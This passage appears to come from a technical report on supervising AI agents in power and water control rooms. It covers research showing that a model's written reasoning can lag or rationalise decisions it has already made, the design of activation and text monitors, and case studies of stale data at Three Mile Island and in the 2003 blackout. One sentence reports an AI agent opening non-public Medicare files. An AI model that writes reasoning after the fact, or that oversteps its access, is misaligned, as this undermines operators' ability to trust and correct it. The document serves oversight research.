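The text can be out of date even when the gap is near zero. A monitor that was always 20 points behind the probe would have the same slope, so the gap would be zero. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead of the monitor. Some of the large gap on MMLU may also come from the monitor's instructions to reply that it couldn't tell rather than guess too early.

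Still, much of the later text on MMLU made little difference to the answers. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident, and using the probe's prediction as the answer, cut token use by 68 percent and kept 97 percent of the accuracy. In the smallest version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning, while in the full model it was accurate almost immediately. A capable agent's text is therefore likely to trail its decisions most on routine questions, which make up most of a control room's work.

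Phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" carry some information. In 215 of 522 MMLU answers, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent from start to finish. R1 changed course in the text less than half as often in these answers as in the others, 0.020 times per step against 0.045. But changes in the text did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's prediction, so "wait" does not show when the model's decision changed.

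### The logit lens and a ten-step trace

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured the timing step by step in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which is the J-lens without its averaged table J:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)).

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring table W to the activations h of an earlier layer, as if the model picked its next token there. If the four options score 2, 1, 0 and 0, the lens gives the first a probability of 61 percent among the four.

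At the end of each reasoning step, Li and colleagues recorded the probability of the correct answer and counted the model as committed if that probability exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The agreement score is the share of steps at which these two yes-or-no results match. The timing gap is the number of steps from the internal commitment to the written answer.

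In this invented trace, the agent chooses among four switching plans, and plan C is correct:

| Step | Probability of plan C | Committed? | Plan C in the text? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.06 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.64 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | 0.85 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | 0.86 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 | 0.86 | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | 0.87 | Yes | No | No |
| 8 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
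| 9 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0.97 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Five of the ten steps match, so the agreement score is 50 percent. The agent commits to a plan at step 3 and names it at step 8, so the timing gap is five steps.

Agreement averaged 61.9 percent across the nine models and seven reasoning tests, and it depended more on the test than on the model. On ProsQA, which involves planning paths through a graph, the models averaged only 27 percent, and one of them, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 4 percent.

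Li and colleagues then sorted 168,302 detected mismatches into overlapping types. In the most common type, which made up 58.0 percent of mismatches, the probability of the answer changed by less than 0.02. Steps 5, 6 and 7 of the trace are of this type. Li and colleagues interpret such steps as text written after the answer had stabilised.

That interpretation is probably right for many of the steps, but the definition also covers steps it doesn't fit. If the agent had begun by listing all four plans, Plan C would be "in the text" from step 1, before the agent had committed to any plan. Step 2 would then be a mismatch with almost no change in probability, and the method would count it as text written after commitment. To check their interpretation, the researchers examined 1,704 steps of this type, less than 2 percent of the total, and found that the model was committed to the answer in all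 of them.

The score also tracks the correct answer rather than the answer the model eventually gives, so a model that gets a question wrong can score perfect agreement if neither its activations nor its text ever reaches the right answer. This may inflate the nine models' 78 percent average on GPQA-Diamond. In a separate test on 40 of those questions, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, got none right on its first attempt.

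Cutting the reasoning short tests more directly whether a step matters. Li and colleagues cut it at a step of the common type, forced an answer, and compared the result with that of a cut one or two steps away. On a logical-deduction test, accuracy was 8 points higher when they cut at the step of the common type, which suggests that the text after it was not needed. On GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test MATH-500, accuracy did not differ.

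### A boundary in the middle of the reasoning

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used forced answering after every sentence. They tested three open-weight models on mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond, and kept only questions that a model got wrong without reasoning. They tracked the model's final answer, whether or not it was correct, which avoids the problem with Li and colleagues' score.

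Confidence mostly rose in one jump. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 percent. Even on questions that a model could not answer without reasoning, a large part of the text came after the answer had settled.

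To compare the text on the two sides of the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems and forced a new answer:

| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more. But 28 percent of the answers changed when half the later numbers were wrong, so the model still uses what it writes after the boundary. The comparison also favours the later text somewhat, because when the researchers introduced errors before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so the model had no chance to correct them.

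### An exact definition of commitment

A probe may pick up information that the model itself is not using, and forced answering inserts text that the model did not write. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid both problems by computing commitment from the model's own probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, they calculate how likely the model is to continue with each answer and take the difference of the logarithms:

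δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

If only these two answers are possible, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)), which is 88 percent when δ = 2 and 12 percent when δ = −2. The commitment time is the first token at which δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which the favourite never changes. The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time until a program can read the answer in the text.

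Suppose the question is whether to open the breaker, and the agent writes "yes" at token 60. Before that, δ takes these values:

| Token | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 1.2 | 2.6 | −0.4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The commitment time is token 40 and the lead is 20 tokens. Token 20 doesn't count as the commitment time because the favourite changed at token 30. An engineer watching live would have seen a confident "yes" at token 20 and couldn't have known it would not last, so the commitment time can be known only afterwards.

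Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on simple arithmetic. The model had to fill in a five-line template and end with a verdict, such as whether the sum of four numbers was even. On three versions of that question, the verdict came after 41 to 54 tokens, and the mean lead was 17 to 20 tokens. When the model had to decide which of two sums was larger, the verdict came after 37 tokens, and the mean lead was 31.

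Some of this lead comes from the template. In the even-or-odd task, the line before the verdict already states whether the total is even, so a person would know the answer before the program counted it as given. The timing on the comparison task is more informative, because the model got 16 percent of those questions wrong. In eight wrong cases the researchers examined, the model had committed to the wrong answer an average of 19 tokens before writing it. The measure therefore shows what the model will say, whether or not the answer is correct.

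### Whether an early answer is already a decision

An answer that can be read early from the activations may be a guess that the model would still revise, rather than a decision. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 on which the probe first favoured the answer correct for Python 2. Confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. Scalena and colleagues often found that the model made confident guesses before the boundary and later dropped them. Solutions with such guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without.

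The methods can also indicate a decision when the model has not made one. A forced answer shows what the model would say if it had to answer now, but the model may work that answer out only when forced. A probe may detect a word the model is about to write. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes this signal from the final answer.

Changing the activations is a stronger test. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reasoning models would call a tool, a choice similar to an agent deciding whether to issue a command. A linear probe predicted the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the choice flipped in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning often justified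 the new choice. In the cases that flipped, the early signal influenced both the action and the text. Zhang and colleagues saw a much smaller effect when they pushed their model's activations. Even at the strongest setting, the mean shift in δ was 0.12, compared with a typical margin of 2.6, and no written answer changed.

In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model had to decide whether to intervene or abstain, and when it decided depended on whether it reasoned first. With reasoning switched off, a probe predicted the decision from the activations at the end of the prompt with a score of 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With reasoning switched on, a probe before the first word of reasoning scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 obtained from the text alone, and the decision became readable only near the end of the reasoning. An engineer therefore can't assume either way whether an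 agent has decided before it starts to write.

These experiments also differ from control-room work. Most used questions with one short answer, which makes commitment easy to measure. An agent might instead produce a sequence of six switching actions and revise the fourth after seeing the result of the third. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents or tool use, and say that a commitment boundary may not exist there or may look quite different. These researchers read the activations of open-weight models, none of which ran a plant.

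Task difficulty does not reliably predict how far the written reasoning will trail the decision. R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond is the best evidence that the text and the model's internal state change together on hard problems. GPT-OSS showed the same pattern more weakly, and Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty. The grid company would therefore have to measure the delay on its own agent.

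### A monitor that reads before the command is released

A delay between the decision and the written reasoning does little harm if the monitor holds the command until the agent has finished writing, and the text gives the action and the grounds for it. The monitor can then check the stated grounds against the meters, recalculate the load on the neighbouring lines, and reject an action that breaks a fixed limit. These checks work the same way whether the agent committed at token 52 or token 272.

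The monitor should be more careful about crediting the agent with checking its own work. Suppose the text ends with "the neighbouring lines stay below 90 percent of their limits, so the breaker can be opened". The agent may have written this after committing to the proposal, so it may not be a test that the proposal had to pass. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in an open-weight model, though its evidence from activations is only preliminary. It reports that the reasoning often took proper account of the premises, but the answer did not reflect it. The agent's text could likewise mention the 8:40 postponement and still end with a proposal to open the breaker.

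An engineer can edit the written check to test whether it affects the agent's decision. In a copy of the case, the engineer changes the calculated load from 90 percent to 130 percent, deletes everything after that figure, and runs the agent from that point 20 times. If the agent still proposes opening the breaker in 19 of the 20 runs, its written checks offer little protection in cases like this, and separate software should do the load calculation. If it withdraws the proposal in most runs, the calculation affects the decision. The test doesn't require access to the model's activations, but the vendor has to let the engineer restart the agent from edited reasoning.

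Reasoning written after the decision is a bigger problem for a monitor that is supposed to interrupt the agent partway through. If the first sign of a mistake is in the last sentence, the monitor has only the moment before the command goes out to stop it. An activation monitor could signal earlier. Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to recognise when a model had reached its final answer. On problems like those in its training, the probe for gpt-oss-20b signalled within two sentences after that point in 92 percent of cases and before it in 6 percent. However, the probe for Gemma 4 missed the point altogether in 25 percent of cases, and the one for Qwen3-14B signalled too early in up to 21 percent of cases on unfamiliar tests.

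With 200 proposals a day, early signals in 6 to 21 percent of cases would produce 12 to 42 signals a day about decisions the agent might still change. These would be a nuisance if each one alerted the operator, but would do little harm if they only triggered software to fetch the current on line 12 and start the load calculation while the agent was still writing. The signal should not be used to release a command early. When Scalena and colleagues stopped gpt-oss-20b at the probe's signal on logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97 to 86 percent.

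The signal can also help whoever reviews the text afterwards. If it appeared at token 60 and the load calculation begins at token 200, the reviewer has reason to doubt that the calculation influenced the proposal and can run the editing test on that case first.

Engineers would also have to retest such a probe whenever the format of the agent's input changes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a linear readout of δ correlated at 0.95 with the true value when they trained and tested it on the same prompt wording. When they trained it on the other versions of the task and tested it on a reworded prompt, the correlation fell to 0.44. A new layout for the outage log could have a similar effect.

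## Delays between the plant, the monitor and the operator

If the agent writes 50 tokens a second, its 400 tokens of reasoning about line 12 take 8 seconds. A probe that detects the decision before it appears in the text can save only part of that time. The rest of the path from the plant to the operator and back often takes minutes, because readings are delayed until the next scan, reports queue behind other reports, and an operator finishes a telephone call before looking at the screen. How dangerous these delays are depends on how quickly the plant can be damaged.

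### A budget of seconds, minutes or hours

The process safety time is the time between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nobody and nothing intervenes. Every step of the response has to fit inside it:

sensing + transmission + AI processing + monitoring + display + human decision + actuation < process safety time.

Actuation lasts until the equipment's action has taken effect, so for the small balancing tank it includes the 20 seconds the pump takes to stop. Engineers use the longest time each step can take, because an event that occurs just after a scan waits almost a full cycle for the next one.

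*August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 power failure in north-eastern North America, gives typical update intervals for a grid at that time. Control centres exchanged live data every 2 to 4 seconds, and FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, normally refreshed its operators' screens every 1 to 3 seconds. The regional grid coordinator, MISO, usually ran its state estimator every 5 minutes. A state estimator combines scattered measurements with a model of the network to work out the voltages and the flow on every line.

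Suppose opening the breaker on line 12 overloads a neighbouring line, which can carry the extra current for 15 minutes before it overheats and sags towards the trees. With the Task Force's figures where they exist and invented ones elsewhere, the budget is:

| Step | Longest time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and transmission | 4 s | Task Force |
| Wait for the state estimator | 300 s | Task Force |
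| Agent's reasoning | 8 s | Invented |
| Monitor's check | 5 s | Invented |
| Display | 3 s | Task Force |
| Operator's decision | 240 s | Invented |
| Actuation | 30 s | Invented |
| Total | 590 s | |

The delays total just under 10 minutes, which leaves 5 minutes to spare. The state estimator and the operator account for 92 percent of the total, so a faster language model would barely reduce it. The delays would exceed the available time if the operator took more than about 9 minutes to decide. They could also exceed it if the readings arrived slowly, because some SCADA systems took several minutes to collect a full set.

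A disturbance in grid frequency leaves much less time to respond. Frequency is 60 hertz in North America and rises when generation exceeds demand. POWER (2026), a trade magazine, reports that a transmission line fault in July 2024 led data centres to drop about 1,500 megawatts of load almost at once, which briefly raised the frequency to 60.047 hertz. The Task Force's rule of thumb, 0.1 hertz for every 3,200 megawatts, gives the same rise. The data centres were customers and did not control the grid. Cryptocurrency mines in Texas have dropped between 17 and 95 percent of their consumption within milliseconds of a fault. NERC, the organisation that writes North America's grid reliability standards, says such events leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

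On a small island grid the same imbalance would matter far more. After a sudden loss of generation, the frequency at first falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2H),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing share of generation, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated power. With 10 percent missing and H at 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.75 hertz a second. If relays start to disconnect customers at 59.3 hertz, they act after 0.93 seconds, before the agent has written its fiftieth token.

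The hilltop tank with the stuck sensor, by contrast, takes 11 hours to run empty. These differences determine what people can usefully do:

| Event | Time available | Human oversight that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of generation or load | Seconds or less | People set the relays and limits beforehand and study the logs afterwards |
| Overloaded or lost line | Minutes | An operator approves each action, using current data |
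| Stuck sensor on the hilltop tank | Hours | An operator compares other meters, asks colleagues or sends someone to open the hatch |

People make their decisions about the fastest events months ahead. In July 2026 the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year.

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI may not respond within the time limits of operational technology, and that when it controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. Partly because of these delays, they advise operators to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop. In an event that lasts one second, however, a person in the loop adds more delay than the plant can tolerate, so following the advice means leaving the response to conventional relays.

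The agencies recommend sending data out of the plant network through one-way links and audited staging buffers. This protects the equipment from intruders, but it can also make the agent's data older. The agencies give no figures for any added delay, so a company has to measure it.

### The age of a report

The age of a report is the time elapsed since the newest event that the report on the operator's screen reflects. If the newest information on the screen describes the plant as it was at time u, its age at time t is

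age = t − u.

An estimate keeps aging until a newer one replaces it. If the state estimator starts every 5 minutes and needs 1 minute to finish, each result is 1 minute old when it appears and 6 minutes old just before the next one appears. The average age is 3.5 minutes, the processing time plus half the interval between results.

A fast connection therefore doesn't guarantee fresh information. In 2003, grid companies reported line outages to one another through a shared data exchange, and some updated it only once a day. An agent that fetched a line's status from such an exchange in one second could still get yesterday's status. *Age of Information* (2020), a survey of research on measuring how old information is, treats age as an end-to-end measure that includes the wait for an update as well as the time in transit.

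### Why more reports can make the newest one older

Reports often pass through something that handles them one at a time, such as a printer, an operator or a language model that checks each one. Suppose reports arrive at random at an average rate λ and the monitor takes them in order of arrival. It can process μ of them per second on average, with random processing times. Its load ρ = λ/μ is the share of the time it is busy. Kaul, Yates and Gruteser derived the average age of the newest processed report:

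average age = (1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

The 1 in the brackets comes from processing, 1/ρ from waiting for a new report to arrive, and the last term from the queue. For a monitor that needs 10 seconds per report on average, the formula gives:

| Load ρ | One report every | Average age in processing times | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 s | 11.0 | 110 s |
| 0.3 | 33 s | 4.5 | 45 s |
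| 0.53 | 19 s | 3.5 | 35 s |
| 0.7 | 14 s | 4.1 | 41 s |
| 0.9 | 11 s | 10.2 | 102 s |
| 0.99 | 10.1 s | 100 | 1,000 s |

The information is freshest at a load of about 0.53, when the monitor is idle almost half the time. If a manager tried to use that idle time by raising the reporting rate from one report every 19 seconds to one every 11, the newest information on the screen would become three times as old.

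The best reporting rate also depends on the other traffic in the queue. *Real-Time Status Updating*, by Yates and Kaul, shows that when several sources share one queue, each has a best rate for a given amount of other traffic. A rate that suits a quiet day may therefore be too high in a storm, when other equipment is sending alarms and the operator most needs current readings.

The queue forms because arrivals and processing times are irregular. If a report arrived exactly every 10 seconds and each took exactly 10 seconds to process, the monitor would always be busy, but no report would wait and the average age would be only 15 seconds. Routine measurements can come close to this pattern, but alarms tend to arrive in bursts.

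### Correcting from old readings

Old readings do more harm when a controller keeps acting on them. The hardware test described earlier, in which a slow radio link turned a stable tank into one with growing swings, was one example. Control engineers use a general rule for the delay a loop can tolerate:

tolerable delay = phase margin / crossover frequency.

When the water level swings up and down in a regular wave, the controller pushes back. The slower the swing, the more time the controller has to change the level. At the crossover frequency, the change it makes is as large as the swing itself. The phase margin is how much later in the swing the push could come before it would sustain the swing instead of damping it. Engineers measure it in radians, with 6.28 radians to a full swing.

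Suppose the balancing tank uses the same rule as the hilltop tank, 200 litres per second more for every metre below the setpoint. With a floor area of 5 square metres, an error of 1 metre makes the level move at 0.04 metres a second, so the crossover frequency is 0.04 radians per second. Because a tank simply accumulates whatever flows in, its phase margin is a quarter of a full swing, or 1.57 radians. The tolerable delay is

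1.57 / 0.04 = 39 seconds.

With a delay of exactly 39 seconds, the swing never dies out. When the rising water passes the setpoint, the controller is still receiving the reading from the lowest point of the swing, 39 seconds earlier, so it commands the most extra inflow. With a delay of 30 seconds, each swing is less than half as high as the one before. With 50 seconds, each is about 1.9 times as high, so a disturbance of 5 centimetres grows to about 35 centimetres in three swings, or a little over nine minutes.

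The same controller can tolerate a delay of 65 minutes on the hilltop tank, which has 100 times the floor area of the balancing tank. An engineer who tested it on the hilltop tank and then moved it to the balancing tank would have no warning of the problem.

Human operators can cause the same swings. During the trouble in 2003, the operators' screens at FirstEnergy took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Someone who ran the balancing tank from a screen with a 59-second refresh, and applied the controller's rule once per refresh, would add or remove 2.36 times the amount needed each time. A level 10 centimetres too high would become 13.6 centimetres too low, then 18.5 centimetres too high.

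### The alarm printer at Three Mile Island

Two accidents, neither involving modern AI, show the effects stale information can have in a control room. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as designed, but then failed to close, so cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours.

*The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, states that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The computer printer that recorded alarms ran more than two hours behind events, about as long as the leak lasted. At one point the printer jammed, and the plant lost some of the record.

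The age formula requires a load below 1, so it doesn't apply when alarms arrive faster than the printer can print them. The delay then grows for as long as the burst continues. If alarms arrive at twice the printer's speed, for example, after four hours it will be printing alarms that are two hours old.

A faster printer might not have saved the reactor, because the operators were also misled by a valve indicator light that responded promptly. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, but the operators believed that the valve had closed and did not heed other signs that it was open. They also worried about overfilling the system, so they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the reactor core uncovered. An AI agent that reports a valve as closed because it sent the command would mislead operators in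 the same way, even if it reported immediately.

The Commission blamed the operators' actions most directly, but traced these to poor training, confusing procedures and a control room not designed for accidents. Engineers had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, which develops too fast for people to respond and therefore requires automatic equipment. They had paid less attention to small leaks, which develop more slowly and whose outcome can depend on what people do.

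Finding the fault sooner can make a large difference. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open, and the operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. Someone closed a second valve behind it after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. The comparison is imperfect because Davis-Besse was running at only 9 percent of full power.

### The silent alarms of August 2003

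On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in northern Ohio left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Information in the control rooms of FirstEnergy and MISO, the regional coordinator, was out of date.

At 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a result with too large an error because the software still showed an out-of-service line as connected. An analyst corrected the line's status and had good results again by 13:07. To find the problem, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before he went to lunch.

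Someone noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because another line had tripped at 14:02 and the software still showed it as connected too. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly said that the line was in service. Twenty minutes later he phoned the neighbouring coordinator and learned that it was not. The agent that treats line 12 as dead makes the opposite mistake, also because of an outdated status.

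At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. New data queued behind that alarm and overflowed the software's memory. The main server failed at 14:41, and its programs, including the stalled alarm software, transferred automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Paper charts of power flows kept scrolling, but their pens drew a flat line at the last valid value.

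The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer engineers, who did not tell the operators. The engineers restarted the main server at 15:08. Its diagnostics showed every program running, although the alarm program was still frozen, and the engineers did not check with the control room.

The table shows how old FirstEnergy's newest alarm and MISO's newest contingency analysis were at different times during the afternoon. A contingency analysis simulates the loss of further lines or power stations to check for overloads.

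| Time | Event | Age of last alarm | Age of last analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy receives its last valid alarm | 0 min | 67 min |
| 15:05 | A major FirstEnergy line trips after touching a tree | 51 min | 118 min |
| 15:41 | MISO's analysis succeeds again | 87 min | 0 min |
| 15:46 | Only cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customers might still help | 92 min | At most 5 min |
| 16:06 | A last major line trips and the failure spreads | 112 min | At most 25 min |

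The Task Force found that the grid was reliable just before 15:05. After that, the loss of certain further equipment would have overloaded lines beyond their emergency ratings. People therefore had about 41 minutes to act before 15:46, when even cutting off customers may have been too late. MISO's last analysis before the line tripped was old and predated the loss of a 597-megawatt generator at 13:31, so it described a stronger grid than the one the operators were running.

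More recent information was available throughout, because FirstEnergy's system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and a neighbouring utility, AEP. At 14:32 AEP telephoned to say that a line had tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log of it. The Task Force concluded that the operators used their outdated information to discount what others were telling them. They could have searched their displays by hand for current readings, but nobody had told them that they needed to, and the lack of alarms could mean either that the grid was healthy or that the alarm program had failed.

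NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to decisions and failures to act, such as letting trees grow too close to the lines, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. It's fair not to blame the software alone, since FirstEnergy didn't routinely run contingency analyses and its operators might not have recognised the danger even with working alarms. But the alarms would at least have alerted them at 15:05 that a line was out of service.

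### Warnings that take weeks or months

Information can also be delayed between organisations. After the Davis-Besse incident, a senior engineer at the reactor's supplier warned that operators could wrongly turn off the emergency cooling, and urged the company to send out clear instructions. He wrote his memorandum 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but the operators there had received no new instructions when it happened.

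On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was not running infrastructure opened non-public files of Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to show the age of every reading and raise an alarm when it exceeds a limit. That limit is the time available minus the time needed for every step after the data arrive. In the line 12 example, those steps take 286 seconds in total, so with 15 minutes available the data can be at most about 10 minutes old. A 10-minute limit on MISO's state estimator would have triggered an alarm at about 13:10, an hour and a half before anyone noticed the problem.

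An alarm system also needs a regular test signal, because it may have nothing to report for hours. FirstEnergy's software could have sent a harmless test alarm every minute, and a separate device could have sounded a buzzer if two in a row failed to appear on the operators' screens. The operators would then have known about the failure by around 14:17. The buzzer has to be in the control room, since the automatic pages in 2003 reached only the computer engineers.

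Age alarms, which warn that a reading is old, add to the operator's load. If a water company has 2,000 sensors and each loses its connection once a month, the operators get about 67 extra alarms a day. The alarms also depend on the clocks agreeing and on the sensor itself timestamping each reading. If a computer further along adds the timestamp when the reading arrives, an old reading that waited in a queue will look new. Even a correct timestamp won't reveal the hilltop tank's stuck sensor, because it sends a new reading of 4.0 metres every second.

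Priority queues shorten the delay for urgent reports. If the monitor that needs 10 seconds per report runs at a load of 0.9 and handles reports in order of arrival, each takes 100 seconds on average from arrival to completion. If one report in ten is urgent and the monitor interrupts its other work to handle it, urgent reports take 11 seconds on average and the rest take 110. Urgent reports finish much sooner while the others are only slightly delayed, but this advantage shrinks as engineers mark more reports urgent. If half are urgent, they take 18 seconds and the rest take 182.

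The greater drawback of ranking by urgency is that somebody has to decide in advance what is urgent. The designers at Three Mile Island had concentrated on large pipe breaks. If they had also done the ranking, they might have put the signs of a small leak near the bottom, and the operators would have seen them even later.

For measurements, the monitor can go further and drop an old reading whenever a newer one arrives. With the same random arrivals and processing times, the average age becomes

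(1/μ)(1 + 1/ρ),

or 21 seconds at a load of 0.9 instead of 102. Sending more reports then no longer makes the newest one older. But this works badly if processing times are fixed. A monitor that always needs 10 seconds and drops its work for a new reading every 9 would never finish a check. Alarms also need different treatment from measurements, because a newer water level replaces an older one, while a new alarm about a pump does not replace an earlier one about a valve. The software should therefore keep the dropped readings in a log, or investigators will lose the record of brief events.

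If a command is held until someone has checked it, a mistake can be caught before it affects the plant, even when the report arrives late. But the plant may change while the command waits. A command that was safe at 10:15 may be unsafe at 10:25 if a generator has tripped. A held command therefore needs an expiry time, and the software should repeat the load calculation with current readings just before releasing it.

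Human checking also adds delay. If an operator spends 3 minutes on each of 200 proposals a day, checking takes 10 hours. In a storm that produces 25 proposals an hour, one operator receives 75 minutes of work every hour, so after four hours a new proposal waits an hour to be checked. Holding a command for checking is also dangerous when the delay would cause harm. Software can hold a command to open a breaker for routine maintenance, but it should let through a command to stop the pump filling a nearly full tank.

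A plant can tolerate older information if its controller responds more slowly. If the balancing tank's controller adds 100 litres per second for each metre of error instead of 200, the tolerable delay doubles to 79 seconds. However, the slower controller holds the water level less closely. When the outflow rises by 50 litres per second, the water settles 50 centimetres below the setpoint instead of 25.

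Engineers can also limit how far the pump's flow may exceed the outflow. With a limit of 10 litres per second, a faulty controller takes over 8 minutes to raise the water from 4 metres to the brim, compared with 50 seconds at 100 litres per second. That may give an operator enough time to step in, but refilling the tank after heavy use also takes ten times as long. The limit gives no extra time against an outside disturbance. If someone closes the outlet valve while the pump is delivering 100 litres per second, the water still reaches the brim in 50 seconds, and an automatic stop has to act well before then.

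## The operator's task and the power to step in

An automatic stop can keep the balancing tank from overflowing when someone closes the outlet valve, but the operator has to find out why the valve is closed and decide whether to reopen it. The operator also has to handle most other situations for which nobody designed an automatic response. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks require it. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An operator who watches a screen all night without being able to change anything is therefore not overseeing the system.

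### Notice, understand, decide, act

Suppose the agent proposes opening the breaker on line 12 while the line is live. The operator has to notice that this proposal differs from the routine ones, understand that the line's power would shift onto neighbouring lines, decide to reject the proposal, and do so before the command takes effect.

To step in, an operator must notice a problem, understand it, decide to overrule the system, and be able to do so. Each step can fail separately. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 didn't notice the first line failures because their alarms had stopped working. The operators at Three Mile Island noticed plenty of alarms but misunderstood what was happening. An operator who understands the problem may still hesitate to overrule a system that is usually right, and one who has decided to overrule it may lack the authority or a working control.

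If an operator who has completed the earlier steps succeeds at each next one 90 percent of the time, the chance of completing all four is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66.

A better alarm that raises the first figure to 99 percent only raises the total to 72 percent.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must recognise a bad output that looks normal. In synergy, the person must rely on the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, ideally so that the two together do better than either alone. Line 12 requires error detection, because the agent gives no sign of trouble.

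### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who must also watch the automation and take over when it fails. The operator then handles only the hardest cases, and gets little practice for them because the automation handles the routine ones.

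If a learned controller needs a human takeover once a year and ten operators share the shifts equally, each can expect to perform one every ten years. If engineers make the controller ten times more reliable, most operators will retire without ever having taken over. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

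Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. An operator who takes over after an alarm hasn't been adjusting the pump all morning, so they have to work out how the level has been responding while things get worse. The controller may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it. If the town draws 150 litres per second and the pipe can carry 220, a controller that holds the level exactly at its setpoint can compensate for a leak of up to 70 litres per second. The operator sees a normal level until the leak exceeds that, and by then the pump has no capacity left.

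CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that, with AI, staff may lose the manual skills they need during an outage and may miss safety information that the AI has also missed. They recommend keeping people involved in decisions, partly to keep them trained for emergencies.

Automation can make a plant safer even when it leaves operators less skilled at handling difficult events. Suppose operators used to handle 100 difficult events a year and mishandled 1 percent of them, or one a year. With automation, they face only two a year but mishandle 30 percent of them because they are out of practice, which averages 0.6 a year. The plant is still safer than before, and training could improve it further.

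### Vigilance, over-reliance, alarm floods and takeover

Much of the experimental evidence comes from tasks simpler than running a plant. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved one step a second and occasionally jumped twice as far. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. An operator who supervises a reliable AI is also waiting for a rare event, although a control room offers more variety than a single pointer.

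Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested over-reliance with 80 students in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that pointed out events on the instruments and was usually right. When the aid didn't point out an event, those students responded to it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, about 65 percent of responses followed it, even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

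These figures suggest how good an aid has to be. If it catches a share r of events and people always respond to its alerts, the pair catches

r + 0.59 × (1 − r).

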